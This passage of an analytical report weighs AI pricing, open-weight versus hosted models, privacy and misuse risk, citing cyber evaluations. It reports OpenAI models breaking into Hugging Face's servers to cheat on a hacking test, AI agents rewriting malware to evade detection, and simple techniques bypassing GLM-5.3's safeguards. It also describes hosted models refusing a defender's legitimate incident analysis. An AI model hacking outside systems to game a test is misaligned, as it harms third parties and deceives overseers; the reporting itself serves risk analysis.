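| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $120 | $3,600 |
| Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $60 | $1,800 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $30 | $900 |

Discounts can cut these bills a lot. Anthropic charges Opus users $5 per million tokens to store text and $0.20 per million when the model rereads it soon afterward. If 18 million of the agent's 20 million tokens are stored text that the model rereads, the reading costs $13.60 instead of $80, and the daily total falls to $53.60. Customers who can wait get another 50 percent off, but this doesn't suit an agent that has to see each result before its next step.

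Ordinary full-time pay is roughly $5,000 a month in a rich country and $200 in a very poor one. Before discounts, the Opus agent costs 72 percent of a worker's pay in the rich country and 18 times a worker's pay in the poor one. Even Haiku costs four and a half times the poorer worker's pay. A $20 subscription costs 0.4 percent of the richer worker's pay and 10 percent of the poorer worker's.

A firm in the rich country would save money if it could replace a $5,000 employee with a $3,600 agent, but a firm in the poor country could hire 18 employees for the price of that agent. High prices may therefore protect workers in poor countries from automation for a while. They also stop those workers from using agents to compete with people in rich countries.

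Most individuals need far less than a full-time agent. If Opus 5.5 reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 while helping the tenant with her form, the cost is 18 cents. Ten thousand such uses would cost the landlord's firm $1,800, which is unlikely to deter it.

### Why tokens get cheaper while the best results get more expensive

The cost of a result is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. The price per token has fallen quickly. Anthropic still lists the older Claude Opus 4 at $75 per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5 costs $20. It also cut Fable's price from $50 to $40 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. But customers can now usefully buy more tokens than before.

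A programmer might once have asked a single Opus 4 agent to write a million tokens for $75. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. If a thousand agents write 100,000 tokens each, the total is 100 million tokens, which cost $4,000 at Fable's price, not counting what the agents read. The price per token has fallen by almost half, but the bill is more than fifty times as large. The value of the extra spending depends on whether the thousand agents find something that one would have missed.

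The price of a given result usually falls. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI claims GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its main token prices by only 20 percent and its price for stored text by 60 percent. Both cuts are too small to explain the saving, so if the claim is right, the new model also needed fewer tokens.

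Both trends fit Altman's two claims about the cost of AI, but they affect people differently. A patient who wants to understand a lab result benefits as the cost of a good explanation falls towards zero. A small company competing with a large one for a contract needs the best result, and the large company can afford more attempts.

### Models that money couldn't buy

Anthropic offered one of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Access depended less on a person's wealth, which had been Karpathy's concern, than on where they worked. If the selected organisations use the model to repair software that billions of people rely on, those people gain security without using it themselves, much as patients would benefit from the drug-discovery laboratory that Seger and colleagues imagined. But a small company that writes its own software would still have to defend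 it with a weaker model.

The other important decision was a US Commerce Department order in June that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, which it had already released to customers. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July after the department lifted the order, according to Noqta (2026), a technology site.

Subscribers' access then changed again for reasons unrelated to the order. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan could at first spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic planned to end this on 7 July but extended it to 19 July, after which Pro subscribers had to pay separately for the model and Max subscribers kept it. Anthropic had originally intended to remove it from the Max plans too, which Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, attributed to a shortage of compute. Pro subscribers therefore lost Fable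 5 twice within a few weeks, first because of a government order and then because of a pricing decision. People who depend on a hosted model for their work have to plan for both, unlike those who run a model on their own hardware.

Customers who pay for Fable don't always get an answer from it, because Anthropic's safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to older Opus models. The safeguards exist because knowledge in these fields could also help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Researchers and security teams can apply for looser limits. A student who asks an innocent question about viruses may get a weaker model, although Anthropic says it has substantially reduced such mistakes.

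### Zuckerberg's free version and auction

Zuckerberg's plan would divide access differently, combining a free AI agent with an auction of extra compute. In his essay for Meta, he promises that the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but he doesn't explain its rules.

An auction could be consistent with both promises and still leave someone out. Suppose three people each want an extra hour of an agent's time and Meta has two hours to sell. A trader bids $50, a lawyer who earns $5,000 a month bids $20 to have his slides tidied up, and a student who lives on $200 a month bids $4 for help with an exam. In one common type of auction, the trader and the lawyer would win, and each would pay the highest losing bid, which is the student's $4. That is the lowest price that works, because at any lower price the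 student would also want an hour and there would be three buyers for two hours.

But the student offered 2 percent of her monthly income and the lawyer 0.4 percent of his. If the share of income people will give up is a better guide to how much they need something, the hour went to the wrong person. This is Brandtzaeg's objection that auctions follow purchasing power, since they weight how much each person values something by how much that person can pay.

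The objection also applies to ordinary prices, since a fixed price of $10 would have excluded the student too. An auction might sometimes help her. It is morning in Manila when American offices close, so if American firms make up much of the demand, a price that changes by the hour could be low when a Filipino student needs the model. But at busy times rich customers would push up the price she pays, which they can't do immediately under a fixed price.

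For people like her, the size of the free allowance matters more than the form of the auction. A free version that ran a good model for several hours a day would meet most of her needs, whatever traders paid for the rest. Altman's idea of a compute budget for everyone on Earth would help people more if they could also sell their share. The student would then gain whether she used her hour for the exam or sold it to the lawyer. Zuckerberg commits Meta to offering a free version but doesn't say how capable it would be or how much anyone could use it.

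### Differences between countries

OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, three times the number Karpathy gave in 2025. That is a lot of people for such a new technology, but it's only about one in seven worldwide, and the total doesn't show how use differs between rich and poor countries.

OpenAI sets local prices for its Go plan in some markets, and Anthropic's price for its Pro plan varies by region. However, Anthropic has no standing discounts on its individual plans, and it offers even its free version only in supported countries. Charging by the token can also make models more expensive to use in some languages, because the same text can take more tokens in one language than in another. If a question takes twice as many tokens in Burmese as in English, a Burmese speaker pays twice as much to ask it.

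Price may not be the main obstacle. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, replying to Zuckerberg for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argue that he writes as if a company could simply supply access to "everyone". In Southeast Asia, whether people can use AI also depends on reliable electricity, internet connections, digital skills and the institutions around them. Singapore's government is among the best prepared in the world for AI, while other countries in the region lag on connectivity and skills. American and Chinese controls on computer chips also affect what the region's countries can build for themselves.

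Trajano and Luyt also question whether the models handle every language and culture well. They point to SEA-LION, a Singaporean family of models built around Southeast Asian languages and cultures, as an alternative to models that reflect the assumptions of the places where developers train them. Karpathy was impressed that chatbots can converse in anyone's native language, including its slang. These views can both be right, because a model might write perfect Tagalog and still be much less reliable on eviction law in Manila than in California.

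Trajano and Luyt's other objection is Meta's record. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries by saying that everyone deserved information and tools. Facebook later helped to spread hate speech in Myanmar, according to UN investigators, and election disinformation in the Philippines. Trajano and Luyt don't claim that the subsidy caused this, but they think rapid expansion with poor moderation allowed harm to spread widely. AI agents aren't social networks, so they won't necessarily cause the same harms. The comparison is more convincing as a warning about Meta's power. If most people in a country reached AI through Meta, each might be able to do more, while Meta gained influence over how the whole country used it.

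## What do open weights give people that a hosted model does not?

Open weights make people less dependent on any one AI company and on what governments order it to do. Nobody can take back a model that someone has downloaded, and the person who downloaded it can keep their prompts private and change how the model behaves. Companies other than the developer can also compete to run the model for others. Most people need such a company to use the strongest open models, which don't fit on a home computer.

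### A copy that nobody can withdraw

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Customers had no part in this dispute but lost access to the model until July.

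Four days after the order, the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model under the permissive MIT licence, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. If a government gave Z.ai a similar order, the company could stop offering the weights, but copies people had already downloaded would still work. A government could also make it illegal to use the model, but it would then have to find the users one by one, which is much harder than telling one company to switch off a service.

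People who rent an open model from a hosting company have weaker protection, since the host can drop the model or go out of business. But they can move to another host that runs the same model. Fable 5 customers could not do this, because only Anthropic had the weights.

### Private prompts

Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The reason is sensible, but a thief, a dishonest employee or a government might obtain the data in that time. A model that runs on the user's own computer doesn't create a record anywhere else.

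Some hosts offer nearly as much privacy without users needing their own hardware. For $20 a month, Maple AI runs open models in trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a processor meant to stop even the operator from reading what happens inside. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, finds it as easy to use as Claude. Thomas Hegghammer (2026), an academic whose research material includes jihadi propaganda, writes in *Are local LLMs worth it?* that he prefers TensorX, a European host that promises not to store conversations. He trusts it with his taxes, emails and diary.

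Maple's customers rely mainly on the hardware working as designed, while TensorX's customers rely mainly on the company keeping its word. With open weights, any company can offer either kind of protection. A closed developer could offer them too, but its customers would have to wait until it chose to.

A private model can still leak information through its actions. When Lee asked Maple's chatbot to find projects based on a leaked government database, the chatbot ran several web searches, and search engines can record searches even if nobody else can read the conversation. Lee also warns that an agent with access to someone's files might delete or share them by mistake, and suggests running the agent in an isolated virtual machine.

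### Changing how a model behaves

Maple offers a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash whose weights someone has altered to remove its safeguards against hacking requests. Lee recommends it for security research, where an ordinary model may refuse to discuss the attack a researcher is trying to stop. A customer of a hosted model can give it different instructions but usually can't alter the model itself.

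People can also train open models further on their own material. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, cites Ben Affleck, who used open-weight models with his own dataset on a recent film project. The same method could help a clinic with its own style of notes or speakers of a dialect that commercial models handle badly.

Few people will alter a model themselves. Lee picked his altered model from a list, so someone else had decided what to change, and he would have needed careful tests to find out whether anything else had changed. But even choosing among other people's versions would help someone in the position Zuckerberg described, whose model refuses to write a letter about standardised tests. People who want help with a crime can use the altered versions too.

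### Several hosts for one model

The developer of a closed model decides who can sell access to it. In mid-2026, Willison found nine providers offering the open-weight model GLM-5.2, almost all at $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for its recent Opus models.

At those prices, the full-time agent that reads 20 million tokens a day and writes 2 million would cost $36.80 a day with GLM-5.2, $150 with Opus and $160 with GPT-5.5. The real saving may be smaller, because GLM-5.2 uses a lot of output tokens. It used 43,000 per task on one set of tests, compared with 26,000 for the previous version. But even if it needed twice as many tokens as Opus for the same job, it would cost about half as much.

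Competition among hosts probably explains some of this, but it's hard to say how much. Nine companies charge almost the same price, perhaps because competition has pushed it close to cost, or perhaps because they all copied Z.ai's price list. The model may also be cheaper to run than Opus.

The online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Revolut's customers benefit only if the bank uses the savings to lower its fees or improve its service.

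Cheaper tokens don't necessarily improve a person's position against a firm, either. Help with the tenant's court form would cost 5 cents with GLM-5.2 instead of 18 cents with Opus 5.5, saving her 13 cents. The landlord's firm would save $1,300 on ten thousand uses of the same size, paying $500 instead of $1,800.

### What hardware does an open model need?

A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes of memory for its weights at two bytes per parameter. People who run models at home often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which reduces this to about 15 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. The model also needs working memory for the text in the conversation, and longer text needs more.

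Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each word fragment. This makes them faster but doesn't make them fit on a smaller machine, because all the parameters have to be in memory in case the next fragment needs different ones.

As a rough guide to cost, Hegghammer paid £1,500 in 2024 for two used graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory in total, or £750 per 24 gigabytes. The table shows how many such cards would hold the weights at 4 bits. It leaves out working memory and the computers the cards would go in.

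| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Cards needed | Cost of cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | £750 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 16 | £12,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (reported) | 1.4 TB | 59 | £44,250 |

Forkast gives the parameter count for GLM-5.2. Building a 59-card machine at home would not be sensible, but the total cost is close to Hegghammer's estimate of £30,000 to £40,000 for running a model such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

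A good laptop can run a small open-weight model. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro with 36 gigabytes of memory. With its reasoning mode off, the largest passed 84 of the 87 checks run on all three. All three could pull facts out of sentences, call other software and write short functions almost without fault. The smallest, which he would choose for a 16-gigabyte Mac, passed only three of six checks on writing search patterns, even with reasoning on. The largest wrote all ten functions in a coding test correctly in 51 seconds with reasoning off, but only five in 14 minutes with it on. These are one programmer's tests on a small number of tasks, but they suggest that a laptop model is good enough for routine work that someone can check.

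Hegghammer is less impressed after two years of trying. He thinks the best model his two graphics cards can run at a decent speed, Qwen 3.8 27B, could do perhaps 70 percent of the jobs he gives to agents. But he often can't tell beforehand whether it can do a particular job, so he doesn't trust it with anything urgent and important. He uses it mainly to tidy his archive of 3,000 notes and sends nearly everything else to an open model hosted by TensorX.

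He concludes that society should put its effort into private hosting rather than home hardware, just as a solar farm produces electricity more cheaply than panels on separate roofs. Prices support this conclusion, since a $2,500 gaming card costs more than ten years of Maple at $20 a month, and Maple's customers get much larger models. If people had to own the hardware to have privacy, mostly richer people would have privacy. A home model still has advantages for people who have no reliable internet connection or can't risk trusting any host.

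### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average gap at three months and about 7 points, so open models had roughly kept pace.

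The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for questions about assembling IKEA furniture.

Open models can also be much less capable than the best models even when they lag by only a few months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) compared models on a different index in June. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The lag therefore matters most to people who compete with users of the best models.

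Models that fit on a home computer are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Agents became common soon after that estimate, and Hegghammer thinks the gap between home models and the best ones has since grown, because many weaker models are poor at using tools. He rates Qwen 3.8 27B above any ChatGPT model from before 2025, but that standard is well below what an agent needs to work alone for days.

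### Why Hugging Face needed an open model

Hugging Face runs the main website for downloading open models. In July 2026 it found that an AI agent system had broken into its servers over a weekend. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and, according to OpenAI, broke in to cheat on the test.

The attackers had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, and Hugging Face had to work out what they had reached and which passwords and access keys they had touched. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company decided to have AI agents read the log of more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't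 distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, Fortune (2026) reported.

The company turned to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The agents reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the attackers' data and the access keys mentioned in it never left the company's systems. A hosted model with looser limits for approved security teams might have solved the problem of refusals, but the company would still have had to send sensitive records to an outside provider during a break-in.

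This is good evidence that a capable open model can matter in an emergency. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better at the analysis, because the days saved are relative to the usual pace of such work, not to what Claude could have done without its safeguards. Nor does it show that hosted models should have no safeguards, a conclusion Hugging Face explicitly rejected. The company advised defenders to have their own model checked and ready before an attack. Hugging Face benefits when people value open models, but OpenAI independently confirmed that the work with open models had begun before its staff made contact.

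Hugging Face also had engineers and powerful computers that most victims lack. One reader commented on the disclosure to ask whether a small team could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of work. If so, a medium-sized business could afford to run it, but most households could not. Ordinary people benefited indirectly, because a site many developers depend on recovered sooner.

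The best-known candidate for a second case is weak. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a developer said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, but noted that this was one user's claim and not a benchmark.

### Activists and the governments they oppose

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, sees privacy as a matter of physical safety. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read what she types. Her government might request it, or a spy inside the company might steal it. If she runs an open model on her laptop, she can get the same kind of help without telling anyone.

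Payment is another barrier. Gladstein argues that closed models generally require a card from a bank the provider trusts, which excludes billions of people, while anyone can download an open model for free. The Human Rights Foundation has helped dozens of activists from countries such as Venezuela and Afghanistan use AI assistants. Gladstein has seen activists create online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He promotes these tools, and his examples are stronger evidence that they help activists build things than that activists have changed what any government does.

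Gladstein calls open weights the only safe option, and that is nearly right. Private hosts such as Maple are another safe option, and Maple accepts Bitcoin, which helps people without a suitable bank card. But Maple can exist only because developers publish their weights. He also concedes that models small enough for a phone aren't yet powerful enough to run the agents activists need. An activist without a good laptop would therefore have to trust a host, and a government can block a host's website.

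The same government can download the same model and could use it to read intercepted messages, write propaganda or pick out likely organisers from phone records. It also has far more computers than activists do, and data that no activist has. Gladstein accepts that authoritarian states, above all China, already use AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. He argues that this leaves activists no choice but to use AI too.

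As in a dispute with a firm, how much AI helps each side depends on what that side lacks. An activist with no staff may gain help with research, programming and translation, but a police force may have far more recordings than its officers can listen to, and AI would remove that limit. The government could then gain more than the activist, even if both use the same model.

Stopping open releases wouldn't restore the balance between China's government and its critics, though. The government has domestic companies that can train strong models whether or not anyone publishes weights, while its critics have no such alternative. Open weights probably make a larger difference to poorer authoritarian governments that can't train or buy a good model, but in those countries it is much less clear whether the government or its opponents gain more.

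Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warns in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025) that a government could weaken open models, for instance by requiring laptops to report which models they run. He compares open models to photocopiers, which Soviet dissidents used to spread banned texts, but which manufacturers can build to mark each page so that investigators can trace it to a machine.

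### Dependence on the laboratories that release them

People can keep an open model forever, but its developer doesn't have to release another. If the best open model is four months behind the best hosted model today and no new open models appear, it will be sixteen months behind in a year. Its users would still have privacy and control, but they would gradually be able to do less than people who pay for hosted models.

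Companies can also publish a weaker model and sell access to a stronger one. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer, it offered the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 only through developer access, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* reported. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba publishes other Qwen models.

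Lee notes that the most powerful open models come from Chinese companies. A company might stop releasing them once it had enough paying customers, and China's proposed export controls could also restrict them. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 only because Z.ai had released it a month before the attack.

American support also depends on a few companies. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, promoted an open letter in favour of open weights that more than 150 companies signed, and led Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face. When he briefly resigned this autumn, people in the industry feared that Nvidia would lose interest, Gladstein writes. Nvidia has a commercial reason to continue, since people who run open models need chips. But since the acquisition, one company owns the main place to download models and sells much of the hardware for running them.

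Volunteers couldn't easily replace these companies. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 5.8 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. A gaming graphics card that managed 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 1,800 years to do that many. Kimi K2.5 still used less than a tenth of the training computation in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Outsiders with enough computers usually couldn't reproduce an open-weight model either, because they would lack its training data and code.

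Stanley cites George Orwell's view that tanks favour despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while muskets favour ordinary people. By that standard, a small model on a laptop has become something like a musket. Training a frontier model is still like building a tank, and so is running one of the largest open models without a host. Hosts also need compute, and a few large companies reportedly own most of it. A user who leaves OpenAI for a hosted open model may therefore escape OpenAI's rules and prices but still depend on computers that Microsoft or Amazon owns.

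## How much harm does wide access make possible?

Open weights free activists and researchers from a provider's rules, but they do the same for criminals. Some criminals also get what they want from hosted models, because providers don't catch everyone. Very few people want to do serious harm, but if one user in a million does, a model with 100 million users has 100 users who do.

### From users to expected attacks

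The expected number of successful attacks is the number of people with access, times the share who try, times the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose 100 people each make one attempt, and 0.1 percent of attempts would succeed without the model's help. The expected number of successes is then 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent. If the model raises the success rate to 1 percent, the expected number rises to 1 and the chance of at least one rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

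| People with access | Share who try | Success rate | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. A provider knows roughly how many people use its hosted model, but nobody knows how many run a downloaded one. The share of users who try an attack is unknown, and so is the success rate for any attack that has rarely or never happened. The inputs also affect each other, because a model that makes an attack look feasible could raise the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

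Cutting access from 100 million people to 10 million offsets a tenfold rise in attackers' success rate. This assumes that attackers are as likely as other users to lose access, but they may work harder to keep it.

The chance of at least one success also depends on whether attempts succeed or fail independently. If all 100 attackers rely on the same software flaw, one repair can stop them all. In the extreme case, they all succeed or all fail together. If each attacker has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is then 1 percent, compared with 63 percent if the attempts were independent, but all 100 attacks would succeed at once.

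For scams, the expected number of successful ones matters most, because the total harm is roughly that number times the average loss. A single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, so the chance of even one matters more than the expected number.

### What a release adds

In the example, there was a 10 percent chance of a successful attack without the model, so the model adds only the other 53 percentage points, which are its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk for open models as the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, hacking and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly measured marginal risk.

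*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps that researchers have proposed for assessing the risk added by releasing an open model. An analyst should specify the threat, estimate how large it is without open models, and examine existing defences. The analyst should then show how much the release adds to the threat, judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

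An open model can, for example, write a convincing fraudulent email, but criminals sent such emails long before language models, and spam filters and bank checks stop many of them whoever writes the text. The model increases the harm only if its emails get past those defences more often or if it lets criminals send many more of them.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that experience with earlier technology suggested a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. They were writing about models far weaker than today's, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences changed. Some of them worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which gain from open releases.

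How much harm an open model adds also depends on what it is compared with. If it can plan and carry out a break-in, it adds a lot compared with a search engine. Compared with a hosted model of the same strength, the main added risk is that no one can enforce safeguards or monitor its use. Compared with last month's open model, it may add almost nothing. But increases that look modest individually can compound. If each of five releases raises attackers' success rate by 60 percent over the one before, together they raise it more than tenfold. And once one company has released a dangerous model, a competitor can truthfully say that releasing a similar one makes little difference.

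### How dangerous abilities spread

Even if nobody published model weights, dangerous abilities would spread as AI became cheaper to build. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, separates two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The "performance effect" is that everyone can train a better model on the same budget.

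Suppose training becomes ten times as efficient. A model that cost $100 million to train now costs $10 million, so many more organisations can build one. A laboratory that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion. Any given ability therefore reaches more people, while the best-funded developers move further ahead. Those developers usually discover a dangerous ability first, so they and anyone they choose to help have some time to prepare before others get it.

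Publishing weights shortens that time. The ability spreads as soon as one developer with enough money to train the model releases its weights, because everyone else then pays only to run it.

The performance effect doesn't guarantee safety. Defenders with the newest model may stay ahead of attackers in hacking skill, but an ability can be dangerous once it reaches a certain level, whatever others can do. For example, a person who can make a deadly virus is still dangerous even if a government laboratory understands viruses better.

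### Open and closed models on hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much time defenders have in the case of hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which were divided into four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited an expert with at least ten years of it.

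The researchers also had models attack simulated computer networks. One network represents a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

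The open models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched on the short tasks. The table uses developers' advertised prices. The first two rows cover tasks that both models solved every time, and the last two cover network attacks that used 100 million tokens.

| Test | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
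| Network attack | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| Network attack | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

With $100, someone could pay for eight of the short tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 357 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The earlier calculation allowed each attacker one attempt, so it leaves out the extra attempts that low prices make possible. But DeepSeek's model did worse than GLM-5.2 on the company network, so cheap attempts at a long attack may also be less likely to succeed.

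AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who react and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because its researchers didn't try to maximize those models' performance.

The best-funded developers have also moved ahead, as Pilz, Heim and Brown would predict. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack on the same simulated company network, while GLM-5.2 stalled much earlier.

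The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6's. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. Kimi K3, another open model, scored 32 percent when CAISI tested it later.

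GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused to help build an attack in the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI used to test for refusals. Defenders also build attacks to confirm that a flaw is real, so a model can't always distinguish attackers from defenders. Hugging Face ran into this problem when hosted models refused to help it after a break-in at the company.

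### What attackers have done with hosted models

Test scores don't show whether criminals can use these abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some evidence from the company's own service. It describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and biological misuse.

A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. The group's human members stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

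Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, also used Claude. Some of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic concludes that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that states had over individual hackers. The cases partly support this, since people working alone or in small groups attacked many victims. But Anthropic chose notable cases and had no comparison group without AI, and ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before. The cases are better evidence that capable criminals use AI than of how much it adds to what they could already do.

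These cases also show that hosting a model is a limited safeguard. They all happened on models that Anthropic could monitor, and one attacker spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from another customer. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except one case in which someone illicitly used a model's output to train another. The company partly credits their safeguards, but fewer people could use those models, and it can report only the misuse it detects.

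### Attackers out of a provider's sight

Hosting a model does give investigators a record of its use. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used the best hosted models always risked exposing themselves. Even if they opened fake accounts and persuaded the model to help, investigators could later use the provider's logs to learn their methods, aims and targets. With GLM-5.2, attackers can run a capable agent privately on eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips, without any AI company seeing what they do.

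If attackers switched to open models, AI companies would report less misuse even if the total stayed the same or grew. Z.ai, for example, can't count the attacks people carry out with downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, whereas Anthropic can count those it catches on Claude.

Saxe expects a black market in which some criminals run open models and rent them to others, as criminals already rent and sell malicious software. A reader of his post wondered why criminals weren't already using DeepSeek's strong open models in large numbers, and suggested that such models are hard to run and that ordinary hosts might notice misuse. Criminals who rented models on a black market would avoid both problems.

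There are some signs of the change he predicted. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to researchers at the security company Dream. This isn't clear evidence about open weights, because an open-source agent can also run on a hosted model.

Even so, Saxe doesn't want to restrict open models. He thinks attackers will get capable AI anyway, and that governments and developers make things worse when they keep the best models from defenders. He also thinks defenders have so far been much faster to fix the flaws AI finds than attackers have been to exploit them.

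### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, released in August, gave stronger hacking abilities to anyone with enough hardware. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and found that it could build complete attacks on software without help. In April, Anthropic had considered this ability dangerous enough to restrict Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the technique, but none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards in place.

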